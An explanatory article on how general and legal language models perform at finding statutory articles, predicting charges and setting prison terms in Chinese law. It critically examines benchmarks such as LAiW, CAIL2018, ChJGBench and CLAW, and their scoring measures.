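# Language Models and the Legal Syllogism: How Far General and Legal Models Can Be Trusted to Find the Article, Name the Charge and Set the Sentence

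## The legal syllogism and the tasks that stand for its steps

The legal syllogism is a pattern of reasoning that applies a legal rule (the major premise) to established facts (the minor premise) to reach a judgment (the conclusion). To convict someone of theft, for example, a court needs a rule against theft, a finding that this person did what the rule describes, and a decision that follows from both. Researchers now use the same pattern to test language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text. They set a model a separate task for each step and look at where it fails.

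### Rule, facts and result

Duarte d'Almeida (2019), in *On the Legal Syllogism*, reduces the pattern to three lines, which in slightly plainer words are:

1. For any person, if that person meets condition F, the law requires consequence G.
2. This defendant meets condition F.
3. So the law requires consequence G for this defendant.

Condition F usually consists of several conditions, which lawyers call the elements of the rule, and the facts must meet every one before the rule applies. One of Duarte d'Almeida's examples is a British statute of 1949, under which anyone who fraudulently takes a ballot paper out of a polling station at a parliamentary or local election commits an offence. His first formal restatement of that rule omits the word "fraudulently". The argument is still valid without it, but a voter who took the paper out by mistake would then be guilty.

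Deciding whether the facts meet an element also takes judgment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that "Did they rescue a vessel?" looks like a question about what happened but is sometimes about what qualifies as a rescue under the rule. The German theorist Robert Alexy deals with this by adding premises between the rule and the facts. Each is a rule of classification (whatever is H counts as M, whatever is M counts as F), and a court may need several to connect what a witness saw to the words of the statute.

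In logic, a syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, with exactly three terms that each occur twice. Lawyers use the word more loosely for any deductive argument from a rule and facts, with as many premises as the case needs. The conclusion of a legal syllogism is a statement of what a court ought to decide, not a forecast of what it will decide.

Legal rules have exceptions. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has since become an American citizen. Even the birth may not be accepted by a court without a certificate. The paper also reports that a panel of language models sorted more than a thousand real arguments by type. The legal ones relied almost entirely on inference, while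 mathematical proofs also used analogy, contradiction and division into cases. This gives some support to the syllogism as a description of legal argument, though the result depends on labels that the language models assigned.

### A standard for the reasons a court gives

Courts in civil-law countries, where the law consists mainly of codes passed by a legislature, have a particular reason to follow this pattern. The chapter *Taking Judges Seriously* (2013) traces that reason to Beccaria and Montesquieu in the eighteenth century. They held that citizens have a right to know in advance what they must do and what they risk, and that when the written rules are clear, the judge need only recognise whether a fact falls under one of them. Article 3 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020, English text) contains a version of this idea, under which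 courts may convict and punish only for acts that the law explicitly makes crimes. Dai, Feng and colleagues (2025), who built the *LAiW* tests for Chinese legal work, report that the syllogism began as a way to analyse criminal cases and has since spread to nearly all areas of Chinese law.

The legal syllogism is now defended as an account of the reasons judges publish, and hardly anyone still supposes that it describes how they think. In his 1974 paper on the legal syllogism and the rationality of judicial decisions, the Polish theorist Jerzy Wróblewski treated a decision as the application of a statute to particular facts, and the syllogism as a suitable way to justify it. He separated internal justification (whether the conclusion follows from the premises) from external justification (whether the premises are correct). Judges settle the external question by interpreting the statute and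 weighing the evidence.

Rodríguez (2024), in *Legal Adjudication, Material Correctness, and Moral Objectivity*, explains the distinction in terms of logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false, and sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. He insists that easy cases need correct premises as much as hard ones do, because someone must first judge that the case is easy.

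Wróblewski wrote in a later chapter, *Rationality and the Correctness of a Decision of the Application of Law*, that a justification shows that a decision is rational and also serves as a check on it. The same check works on a model's decision, because a reader can examine whether the stated reasons support the stated result without knowing how the judge or the model reached it. Some philosophers doubt that the syllogism fits judging at all, and Duarte d'Almeida sets it out in order to reject it.

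### One case from the facts to the sentence

Dai and colleagues give an example from their test of whether a model can find the right article. According to the prosecution, two men, Zhu and Sun, went to a house in a Shanghai village early on 16 November 2015. Zhu kept lookout while Sun climbed in through a window to steal, but Sun took nothing. Two days later police stopped Zhu for behaving suspiciously, and he confessed. The model must choose among three articles of the Criminal Law, with a short description of each: Article 133 on traffic accidents, Article 234 on intentional injury and Article 264 on theft. The correct answer is Article 264.

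That answer is right, and it is the start of the major premise. A lawyer next needs the article's wording. The description of Article 264 that Dai and colleagues give to the model covers stealing property, repeated theft, burglary, armed theft and pickpocketing. An English version, the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), has an older wording with only two forms of basic theft, taking a relatively large amount or stealing repeatedly. The difference matters to Zhu because neither older form fits one break-in that yielded nothing, unless the prosecution can show that the pair were after a large sum. Under the newer wording, a burglary can qualify without any minimum amount.

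The minor premise is harder because Zhu never entered the house, so the court needs another rule before it can treat Sun's act as Zhu's. Article 25 provides that rule by defining a joint crime as one that two or more people commit together and intentionally. Zhu went with Sun and kept watch for him, so the facts, if the prosecution proves them, meet that definition. The rule is one of Alexy's intermediate premises, and the code already contains it.

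Whether the two men are guilty of an attempt depends on why Sun stole nothing, which the description does not say. Under Article 23, an attempt is a crime that the offender has begun but fails to complete for reasons independent of his will, and the court may reduce the punishment. Under Article 24, an offender who voluntarily gives up a crime that has caused no harm must go unpunished. If Sun found no valuables in the house or heard someone wake up, this is an attempt. If he changed his mind, Article 24 becomes relevant, at least for him, and the court would have to decide what that means for the man outside.

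The court next has to decide whether Zhu was an accomplice, which Article 27 defines as someone who plays a secondary or supplementary part in a joint crime. If he was, the court must lighten, mitigate or waive his punishment. A lookout seems a natural example of an accomplice, but the court still has to find that Zhu's part was secondary and that he was not a principal offender under Article 26.

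The confession falls under Article 67, and the possible reduction in punishment depends on which paragraph applies. An offender who surrenders voluntarily and confesses truthfully may get a lighter or mitigated punishment, or none if the crime is relatively minor. A suspect who confesses without having surrendered may get a lighter punishment, but a mitigated one only if the confession averts an especially serious consequence. Police stopped Zhu for acting suspiciously, and he then told them about a burglary. Whether that counts as voluntary surrender is a question of the kind Hart described, and the wording of the article does not settle it.

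Under Articles 62 and 63, a "lighter" punishment stays within the range that the law sets for the crime, while a "mitigated" one goes below it. The lowest of the three ranges in Article 264 runs up to three years' imprisonment and also allows short-term custody, non-custodial correction or a fine alone. If Zhu is an accomplice, the court could lawfully choose anything from no punishment to a little under three years in prison. Article 61 requires the court to consider the facts, the nature and circumstances of the crime and the harm to society, but the court cannot deduce a number of months from that wording.

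A written judgment on Zhu would therefore be based on Articles 25, 27 and 67 as well as 264, and on Article 23 if the court finds an attempt, so a model that answers "264" has named only one of the four or five articles needed.

### Four tasks for the steps

Researchers have turned the steps of the legal syllogism into tasks that a computer can mark. Dai and colleagues assign article recommendation to the major premise, element recognition to the minor premise, and both charge prediction and prison-term prediction to the conclusion.

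| Step | What it involves in Zhu's case | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | Finding the provisions on theft, joint crime, attempt and confession | Article recommendation: choosing the article or articles of a code that apply to stated facts |
| Minor premise | Seeing that Zhu acted jointly with Sun, why the theft failed and how he came to confess | Element recognition: marking which legally relevant elements a passage of case facts contains |
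| Conclusion on guilt | Theft | Charge prediction: naming the crime for which a court convicted the defendant |
| Conclusion on punishment | A point between no punishment and just under three years | Prison-term prediction: giving the length of the sentence, in months or as a range |

The tasks match the steps of the syllogism only loosely in places. In *LAiW* each task has its own collection of cases, so no model has to find the article, name the charge and set the sentence for the same defendant. The element task uses labour disputes rather than criminal cases, and the model picks a label such as "no labor contract signed" for a passage of text. A model can therefore do well on all four tasks without connecting a rule to the facts that meet it, which was the step that took the most work in Zhu's case.

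The tasks also give the model the facts. Zhu's story opens with the prosecution's allegations, which the model has to take as true. A court would have to hear evidence first, and much of what Wróblewski called external justification happens at that stage.

Charge prediction counts an answer as correct if it matches the charge on which a real court convicted. This is usually also the charge on which the court should have convicted under the legal syllogism. But a model can learn to predict convictions from clues that no judge could cite as a reason, and the score does not measure whether it has done so.

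### The kinds of model

A general model is a language model trained for many purposes, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen or DeepSeek. Its training text includes a great deal of law, along with many other subjects.

A legal model is a language model trained further on legal text or legal tasks. Its makers normally start from an existing general model, called the base model, so a fair test compares the two. Dai and colleagues do this with several pairs of Chinese models, including ChatLaw and its base model, Ziya-LLaMA.

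Fine-tuning is one way to do that further training. Developers show an existing model many examples of a task, such as case facts paired with the right article, and adjust the model so that its answers come closer to the examples. Another way is to continue the model's original training with a large body of legal text, without questions and answers. Some developers do both.

A supervised classifier, such as one based on the 2018 model BERT, is a smaller and usually older kind of system. It learns from labelled cases to choose from a fixed list of answers, so it can name a charge only if that charge is on the list, and it does not write reasons.

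Retrieval means searching a collection of statutes or cases and giving the model the results before it answers. The model could then read the current wording of Article 264 instead of having to remember which version is in force. It would still have to notice that the facts do not explain why Sun left with nothing. Dai and colleagues tested all their models without retrieval.

### What "trusted" has to cover

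The answer must first be correct, and the question about Zhu is easy to get right. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 98.9 per cent of the questions in that test correctly. A lawyer who relied on the model for the whole case would also need the other articles.

A model should also reach its answer for the right reason. It may reply "264" because the story contains a window and the word "theft", without considering how a man who stayed outside can be guilty of what happened inside. Dai and colleagues attribute lawyers' caution to the models' opacity and to the worry that a missing chain of reasoning could affect the fairness of legal practice. In Rodríguez's terms, a correct verdict based on false premises is still not sound, and the same reasoning will produce a wrong verdict when the facts change slightly.

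Dai and colleagues used the three most frequent articles for their article test, and for charge prediction they kept three of the 149 charges in the original data. The legislature has since amended the code, as the title of LexisNexis' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* shows. Neither result is much evidence of how a model would handle the amended code or a rare offence. To be trusted, a model must also work on cases unlike those it was trained and tested on.

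Finally, the user should be able to notice when the model is wrong. They can check an invented article number against the code in a minute, but an omission is harder to catch. If a model writes a fluent opinion on Zhu and never raises Article 24, only a reader who already knows the provision will notice that it is missing.

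## How the steps are tested and what the scores mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. *LAiW*, which Dai and colleagues presented in January 2025, has fourteen tasks, including the four that test the steps of the syllogism. They concluded from the results that legal models write legal text without the logic behind it. How far the results support that conclusion depends on what each score measures.

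### Fourteen tasks on three levels

*LAiW* has about 11,000 questions, all from datasets that other researchers had published. Dai and colleagues sort the tasks into three levels: collecting the two premises, drawing a simple conclusion from them, and doing a complete piece of legal work.

| Level | Tasks with a fixed list of answers (number of answers) | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental information retrieval | Article recommendation (3), element recognition (20), telling criminal from civil cases (2) | Picking out details such as the victim or the stolen goods; summarising a judgment |
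| Legal principles inference | Charge prediction (3), prison-term prediction (3), outcome of a civil claim (3), point in dispute (10), matching similar cases (2), questions from the judicial examination (4) | None |
| Advanced legal application | None | Writing the court's reasoning; answering questions about a judgment; advising members of the public |

Dai and colleagues tested 18 models, seven legal and eleven general, all without retrieval. The strongest were the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and a June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The others were small, with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each task is scored out of 100, each level's score is the average of its task scores, and the total is the average of the three level scores.

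| Model | Kind | Retrieval | Inference | Application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 80.9 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| ChatGPT | General | 76.0 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | General | 53.7 | 32.0 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | Legal | 39.7 | 27.5 | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| HanFei | Legal | 37.4 | 16.3 | 53.3 | 35.7 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | Legal | 30.9 | 6.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 |
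| ChatLaw | Legal | 58.0 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 25.8 |

Fuzi-Mingcha, the best of the legal models, scored 29 points below GPT-4. Most legal models scored far higher on the third level than on the first two, although a lawyer needs the skills of the lower levels for the third. Dai and colleagues infer that these models have learned to produce legal text without grasping the reasoning behind it. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote only that the models may not align with the logic of legal practice.

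### What each measure counts

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Every question counts equally, so a model can reach high accuracy by getting the common answers right, even if it misses the rare ones.

Precision and recall deal with one answer at a time. For theft, precision is the share of the cases labelled theft that really are theft, and recall is the share of the real theft cases that the model labelled theft. F1 combines the two, and it is low if either of them is low:

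F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A test with many possible answers has an F1 for each answer, and there are several ways to calculate a single score for the whole test. Weighted F1, which Dai and colleagues use for every task with a fixed list of answers, is an average in which each answer counts in proportion to its number of cases. Macro-F1 is the plain average, so a charge with 30 cases counts as much as a charge with 300,000. Micro-F1 is a single F1 calculated from the total right and wrong labels across all answers. It equals accuracy when every case has one correct answer and the model gives exactly one.

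A model can have high accuracy but low macro-recall, which is the average, over all charges, of the share of each charge's cases that the model finds. In *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) trained three simple classifiers on 1.7 million Chinese criminal cases and had each name the charge in other cases, out of 202 possible charges. One of them, a neural network, had the highest accuracy, 97.6 per cent, but a macro-recall of only 21.4 per cent. A simpler method based on word counts had an accuracy of 94.0 per cent and a macro-recall of 56.2 per cent. The ten most common charges cover 79 per cent of the cases, so the network could miss most of the other charges and still have the highest accuracy.

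The Matthews correlation compares the number of correct answers with the number to expect if the answers had nothing to do with the cases. Let *s* be the number of cases, *c* the number of correct answers, *t* the number of cases that truly belong to a given class and *p* the number that the model put in that class. Then

Matthews correlation = (c × s − Σpt) / √((s² − Σp²) × (s² − Σt²))

where Σ means adding up over all the classes. A perfect model gets 1, and a model whose answers are unrelated to the cases gets about 0. A negative value means that the model did worse than that.

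The miss rate is the share of questions on which a model gives none of the permitted answers. Dai and colleagues treat a miss as a sign that the model did not understand the question.

### Giving the same sentence to everyone

The prison-term task in *LAiW* shows why a single score is not enough. The model reads the facts of a case and chooses among no criminal punishment or detention, imprisonment for less than three years, and imprisonment for three to ten years. Of the 349 cases, 253 fall into one class, 70 into another and 26 into the remaining one.

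A program that ignores the facts and always names the most common class gets 253 of the 349 cases right, an accuracy of 72.5 per cent. Its recall for that class is 1 and its precision is 0.725, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Its F1 for the other two classes is 0. Weighted F1 is 0.84 times the most common class's share of the cases, or 60.9 out of 100, and macro-F1 is 0.84 divided by three, or 28.0. In the Matthews formula, c × s and Σpt are both 253 × 349, so the numerator is 0. The denominator is also 0, and by convention the score is then set to 0.

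| Measure | Same answer every time | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 349 | 253 | 228 |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 65.3% |
| Weighted F1 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 has lower accuracy than a program that does not read the case, but a slightly higher weighted F1. Only the correlation shows clearly that GPT-4 was using the facts, though not very well.

When Dai and colleagues added worked examples to the question, the general model Chinese-LLaMA-13B scored 72.5 per cent, 60.9 and 0, exactly the scores it would get by always giving the most common answer.

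The *LAiW* total uses weighted F1, so this weakness also affects the ranking. On prison terms, a constant guess would come third, behind GPT-4 and Baichuan2-Chat and ahead of the other 16 models. Ziya-LLaMA scores higher than ChatGPT (55.6 against 47.4), although its correlation is −0.04 and ChatGPT's is 0.17. HanFei's total would rise by about three points if it named the most common range in every case.

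The task on civil claims has the same problem. HanFei and GPT-4 have similar scores on it, 66.8 and 70.4, but their correlations are 0.02 and 0.27.

### Comparing writing with classification

The argument that legal models lack the logic of law rests on the gap between their scores on the third level and on the other two, but the levels use different measures. The third level uses only ROUGE, which counts how many words, pairs of words and longer sequences a text shares with a reference text. A ROUGE score of 55 and an F1 of 27 are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other does not show that a model writes better than it reasons. The same comparison would imply that GPT-4 reasons better than it writes, because its scores fall from 80.9 on the first level to 58.7 on the third.

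One task on the third level, "case understanding", also needs very little law, because the model answers a question by copying the relevant passage out of a judgment. Llama-7B, which scored 0.6 on writing a court's reasoning, scored 56.1 on this task, and most of the legal models scored over 80. Without this task, the third-level averages fall to 41.8 for Fuzi-Mingcha, 39.4 for HanFei and 32.9 for Lawyer-LLaMA, each only about two points above the model's first-level score. The gap between the second and third levels remains, and a good part of it is due to missing answers.

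ROUGE has another weakness when it is used to score judgments. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChJGBench* that overlap in wording can hide a wrong charge, a missing payment order or a wrong article. A draft that repeats the court's standard phrases but convicts the defendant of robbery instead of theft would lose very little of its score.

Dai and colleagues also compare the language models with supervised classifiers, whose scores they take from other papers. The classifiers score 86.1 for articles, 85.7 for charges and 90.1 for prison terms. GPT-4 scores higher on articles (99.2) and charges (100), although Dai and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are much better at the basic steps. The other papers ran their tests under their own conditions, so even the classifiers' lead on prison terms may reflect an easier test.

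### Short lists and missing answers

GPT-4 has the highest scores on the steps of the syllogism, with 99.2 for article recommendation and 100 for charge prediction. But it only had to choose among three articles, each described in the question, or among three charges, without searching a legal code. In the charge example that Dai and colleagues print, the description of the facts even includes the detail that the defendants conspired to commit six thefts.

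Several legal models failed even the test on articles, mostly because they named none of the three articles. The miss rate was 75.7 per cent for Lawyer-LLaMA, 65.3 for HanFei and 87.7 for LaWGPT. On charges, Lawyer-LLaMA's miss rate was 99.2 per cent. That test required a code number, such as 69 for theft, so a model could identify the crime and still fail by not giving its code.

Weighted F1 makes such results harder to interpret, because an unanswered question lowers recall but not precision. Lawyer-LLaMA answered 243 of the questions on articles and got 128 right. Its accuracy, which counts unanswered questions as wrong, is 12.8 per cent, but its weighted F1 is 20.3.

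A second experiment by Dai and colleagues supports the view that many of the misses were failures to follow instructions. They repeated most of the tasks with worked examples in the question. Lawyer-LLaMA's miss rate on articles fell from 75.7 per cent to 0.3, and its accuracy rose from 12.8 per cent to 50.9. ChatLaw's miss rate on questions from the judicial examination fell from 100 per cent to 2.1. A few examples cannot teach a model Chinese criminal law, so Lawyer-LLaMA must already have been able to do part of the task.

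The models still did poorly when they answered. Lawyer-LLaMA chose the wrong article in nearly half the cases, even though it was given the three descriptions. ChatLaw got 32.2 per cent of the examination questions right, where guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. On prison terms, Lawyer-LLaMA's accuracy rose from 1.1 to 67.9 per cent, but the correlation was −0.03, so it had learned the form of the answer and was using little or nothing from the cases.

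The examples did not help every model. Fuzi-Mingcha's total fell from 40.6 to 28.6 with examples, but its results with them are identical on every task, to the last decimal, to those of its base model, ChatGLM-6B. Two different models are very unlikely to match like that by chance, so one set of results probably appears twice by mistake. If so, the fall is not evidence, as Dai and colleagues take it to be, that examples can interfere with a model's abilities.

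The *LAiW* results show that the small legal models of 2023 were unreliable at choosing articles, charges and sentence ranges, but they do not show that these models write legal text well and reason badly.

### Three judges and fifty cases

Dai and colleagues also had people compare six models' writing with reference texts on two tasks, with 50 cases for each. In the first task, the model wrote the reasoning of a criminal court, and the reference was the reasoning in the real judgment. There were ten cases each of kidnapping, trafficking of women and children, fraud, robbery and extortion. In the second task, the model advised a member of the public.

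The judges were three graduate students from the authors' own research team, all specialising in criminal law. They did not know which model had written which text. For each text they recorded 1 if it was better than the reference and 0 if it was not, and the share of 1s is the model's win rate. For the court's reasoning, the win rates in per cent were:

| Model | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
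|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 74 | 26 | 94 | 65 |
| HanFei | 58 | 34 | 86 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 22 | 58 | 38 |
| ChatGPT | 22 | 18 | 66 | 35 |
| LexiLaw | 18 | 28 | 48 | 31 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | 18 | 12 | 60 | 30 |

On average, the three judges preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's text to the real judgment 65 per cent of the time, and GPT-4's text 38 per cent of the time. They disagreed widely, with Judge C preferring Fuzi-Mingcha's text in 47 of the 50 cases and Judge B in 13. All three rated Fuzi-Mingcha above GPT-4, though Judge B's margin was only 13 cases to 11.

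The judges' agreement scores were modest on this task, from 0.52 to 0.63 for the six models. If these are simple shares of matching verdicts, judges who tossed coins would score about 0.5. Agreement was somewhat higher for legal advice, from 0.52 to 0.80. Dai and colleagues accept that assessing the logic of a judgment may be hard even for experts.

The marking rule also makes the low win rates look worse than they are. A text as good as the court's gets 0, so a model that matched the quality of the real judgment every time would have a win rate of zero. Dai and colleagues read the rates below one half as a sign that fluent writing cannot replace legal logic, but the rates may equally mean that the judges found many texts about as good as the original.

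The order reverses for legal advice. GPT-4 beat the reference answer 85 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 79 per cent and Fuzi-Mingcha 51 per cent. ChatGPT had rewritten these reference answers to be more detailed and better organised. This could favour ChatGPT in the automatic scoring, which gives higher scores to texts that resemble the reference.

Dai and colleagues cite the similarity between the judges' ranking of the models and the automatic ranking as support for the automatic scores. Over six models, the rank correlations are 0.73 for court reasoning and 0.83 for advice. For court reasoning, the automatic ranking comes from civil disputes about private loans and the judges' ranking from criminal cases. The agreement suggests that some models are better than others at sounding like a Chinese court, which may well come from training on court documents. It does not directly test whether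 the law in the text is correct.

### Three other sets of cases

Most of the later results on articles, charges and sentences come from three other sources, which differ from *LAiW* in how many answers a model can choose from and how its answers are marked.

| Test | Source of the cases | Possible answers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 2,676,075 criminal judgments, one defendant each | 183 articles, 202 charges, any whole number of months | Average of micro-F1 and macro-F1 for articles and charges; distance from the real term for sentences |
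| LawBench | Examination questions, requests for legal advice and case material, in 20 subtasks | A short list in some subtasks, free text or a number in others | Right or wrong in six subtasks; F1 variants, word overlap and other scores in 14 |
| ChJGBench | 3,462 civil, criminal and administrative judgments from 2019 to 2024 | No list: the model writes the reasoning and the ruling | F1 for charges and provisions; closeness for fines, prison terms and payments |

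Xiao and colleagues made CAIL2018 from the criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the official website for court decisions. They used each case's description of the facts as the question and extracted the articles, charge and prison term from the court's decision. They removed cases with several defendants and charges with fewer than 30 cases, such as insulting the national flag. They also removed the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, because those do not concern particular crimes.

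This last step removes the provisions on attempt, joint crime, accomplices and confession, so a model can get full marks on a case like that of Zhu, the lookout, by naming only Article 264. *LAiW* took its article cases from this dataset.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition based on the dataset, for which 601 teams registered. The organisers collected 35,922 new cases for the final test after the teams had finalised their models, so no team could have trained on the answers. The best team reached a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836 on charges. The organisers averaged the two scores, so rare charges affect the result without deciding it.

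LawBench covers a wider range of work, and the tested models' raw answers are public, so other researchers can mark them again. According to AIMS's *LawBench*, a page in a Stanford database of benchmark results, only six of the 20 subtasks mark each question simply right or wrong. In those six, an answer that names no option counts as wrong. LawBench scores predicted prison terms by their normalised logarithmic distance from the real sentence.

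ChJGBench comes closest to the work of a court. The model receives the opening of a real judgment, the parties' positions or the charges, and the court's findings of fact. It then writes the legal reasoning and the ruling, without a list of articles or charges to choose from. Hu and colleagues put three complete examples in each question, which should reduce errors in the form of the answer. They also chose the cases so that rare kinds are better represented. In the main part of their formula, a charge 64 times as common as another is only eight times as likely to be drawn, and they mix this with the real distribution at a weight of 30 per cent.

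To mark the long answers, Hu and colleagues have another language model, Qwen3-Plus, extract the articles, charges, amounts and terms, then compute the scores with fixed formulas. Qwen3-Plus was right in 99.4 per cent of 5,000 extractions checked. For three parts of the judgment, including the court's justification, it also decides whether the tested model's point means the same as the court's. This is harder, and its agreement with legal professionals on the justification, corrected for chance, was 0.70 on a sample of 50.

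The score for provisions penalizes omissions that a question with three options can't detect. Suppose the court in Zhu's case had cited Articles 23, 25, 27, 67 and 264. A draft that cites only Article 264 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, but the same answer would be marked correct in *LAiW*. The judgments in ChJGBench cite 4.68 provisions on average. Of the nine models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview has the best score for provisions in criminal cases, 0.746, though it is far newer than the GPT-4 that scored 99.2 in *LAiW*. The score checks only article numbers, so a model that confuses voluntary surrender with confession after arrest loses no points if it cites Article 67, which covers both.

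Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains only published judgments and that the law may change after 2024. They also cannot rule out that the tested models were trained on some of these judgments, which all come from a public website. The same doubt applies to CAIL2018, which has been public for years, and to the parts of *LAiW* that come from it.

The tests score prison terms so differently that the same answer can be right in one and poor in another. If the court imposed 12 months and the model predicts 24, the answer is correct in *LAiW* because both terms are under three years. CAIL2018 adds one month to each term and takes the difference between their logarithms. The score is 1 for a difference of up to 0.2, then falls in steps of 0.2 to 0 for a difference above 1. Here the difference is 0.65 with natural logarithms, so the answer scores 0.4. ChJGBench divides the error by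 the longer term and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.5. If the court imposed 36 months and the model predicts 35, the answer is wrong in *LAiW* but scores 1 in CAIL2018 and 0.97 in ChJGBench.

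## Finding the article that applies

To supply the major premise, a system has to identify which article of a code applies to the facts of a case. A language model can do this from memory. A supervised classifier can learn from decided cases which article usually goes with which facts. A system can also search for the law, either once or in a series of searches that the model plans while it reasons. Researchers have tried all four methods on Chinese cases.

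### Reciting the code from memory

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLAW*, tested how well general models have memorized Chinese law. They collected 306 national statutes from the government's online database, or 424 texts including earlier versions. They split these into 64,849 entries, each dated by version, down to the paragraph and subparagraph, because Chinese judgments often have to cite rules that precisely.

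In one test, the model is given the wording of a provision and the name and year of the law, and must give the numbers of the article, paragraph and subparagraph. In the other, it is given the numbers and the date of the version, and must recite the wording. It cannot search in either test.

None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, did well. Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave the right article number most often, 58.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.1 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 55.8 and Qwen2.5-Max only 24.1. The six American models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored lower still. Average accuracy across all ten was about a third as high for the paragraph as for the article.

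The models also recited statutes poorly. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, Doubao scored 0.45 and GPT-4o 0.02. GPT-4o often got the gist right, but a lawyer quoting a statute needs its exact wording.

DeepSeek-R1 made several kinds of mistake that a reader without the code at hand would miss:

- **Text from a neighbouring rule.** Article 45 of the Advertising Law obliges website operators and others to stop illegal advertisements that they know about. The model recited it correctly and then carried on with the fines from Article 64.
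- **A changed rule.** To Article 172 of the Criminal Procedure Law, the model added a passage on seized property in which the court receives what the real provision sends to the state treasury.
- **An invented rule.** Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law is about foreigners with permanent residence. The model produced a rule on people stranded by natural disasters, equipment failures or traffic accidents.

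It also refused to recite some public laws. It would not give the Company Law of December 2023, for instance, because its knowledge ended in October of that year.

Models do much better on a test that starts from the facts of a case, which neither of these does. In *GLARE*, Yang, Deng and Dou (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the facts of 1,000 criminal cases, and it named the right article in 87.2 per cent of them. Criminal provisions probably appear far more often in training text than, say, the law on ecological protection of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau, which Xu and colleagues ask about in a sample question.

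Good recall did not guarantee good legal analysis either. Xu and colleagues had the same ten models analyse 254 guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court publishes as examples for other courts. Doubao, which had the best recall, came seventh. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, although it had recalled fewer than a quarter of the article numbers. The correlation between article recall and case score was 0.61, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten models.

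### When the law has changed

An amendment can change an article's wording, its number or both, and a model's training text usually contains the old version alongside the new one. When Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for a paragraph of the Civil Procedure Law as revised in 2017, it gave a different rule, which they traced to an older version.

Searching the web does not necessarily help. Xu and colleagues tried the search functions on the official websites of Doubao and DeepSeek. They asked Doubao for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as of 27 June 2017. The legislature passed that law in 1989 and revised it in 2014, and another revision took effect on 1 July 2017, four days after the date in the question. Doubao correctly identified the 2014 revision as the one that applied, but gave Article 11 of the 1989 law, which had since become Article 12. In later attempts it noted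 the new number and still gave the wrong text.

Even the answer key is inconsistent on this question. It gives a sentence about supervision by the public prosecutor as the right answer, but the commentary assigns that sentence to a different article number.

The other question was about Article 82 of the Securities Law as of 31 August 2014, a one-sentence ban on using public funds to trade securities. DeepSeek-R1 found a web page with the 1998 text, in which Article 82 dealt with takeover bids. It identified the date of the page but used the text anyway, because it inferred from two other pages that the article had not changed. These two examples don't establish an error rate, but both models had the right information about dates and failed to apply it.

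A safer method is to filter the collection by date first, so that the model receives only the version in force on the relevant day. The *CLAW* collection includes the dates needed for this. The user still has to supply the right day, which is not always obvious from the facts.

Tests that mark only the article number cannot detect this kind of error. In the case of Zhu, the lookout, a system that read the old text of the theft article, which does not mention burglary, would still get full marks for answering "264". It could then conclude that an unsuccessful burglary was not theft. Conversely, a model that knows the current code may lose marks on CAIL2018, whose judgments are from 2018 or earlier, by naming a provision that the court could not have cited.

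### A classifier proposes and a language model chooses

A supervised classifier uses the facts of a case to give every article on its list a probability, based on the cases it was trained on, and doesn't need the text of the law. It copes well with hundreds of numbered labels but tends to miss details in complicated facts. A language model handles the facts better but has trouble choosing among so many labels.

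*Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (Chi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents Uni-LAP, a system in which a classifier proposes three articles and GPT-4o chooses among them. Because GPT-4o mostly works from those three, the classifier mainly needs to include the right article, and Chi and colleagues changed its training accordingly.

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a number known as the loss. Let *n* be the number of cases, *y* be 1 if article *j* applies in case *i* and 0 if it does not, and *p* the probability that the classifier gives to that article. The usual loss for this kind of task is

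L(usual) = −(1/n) × Σ [ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

where Σ adds up over all cases and all articles. It is small when the articles that apply have probabilities near 1 and the others have probabilities near 0. Chi and colleagues add a second term:

L(top-K) = (1/n) × Σ [ y × p × (1 − M) ]

Here *M* is 1 if the article is among the K most probable, with K set to 3, and 0 otherwise. The term can therefore be nonzero only for applicable articles outside the top three. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two.

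The formula as printed has a flaw. If the right article ranks fourth with a probability of 0.2, the formula adds 0.2 to the sum. Training could halve that amount by lowering the article's probability to 0.1, which moves it further from the shortlist. The usual loss pushes the probability up, and does so more strongly unless the weights are very uneven, so the classifier can still learn. The program that Chi and colleagues ran may also differ from the formula.

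They report better shortlists for every classifier they tried. The table gives the percentage of applicable articles that made the top three. One set of cases is from CAIL2018 and the other is from the European Court of Human Rights, where the task is to name the articles of the human rights convention that a state allegedly violated.

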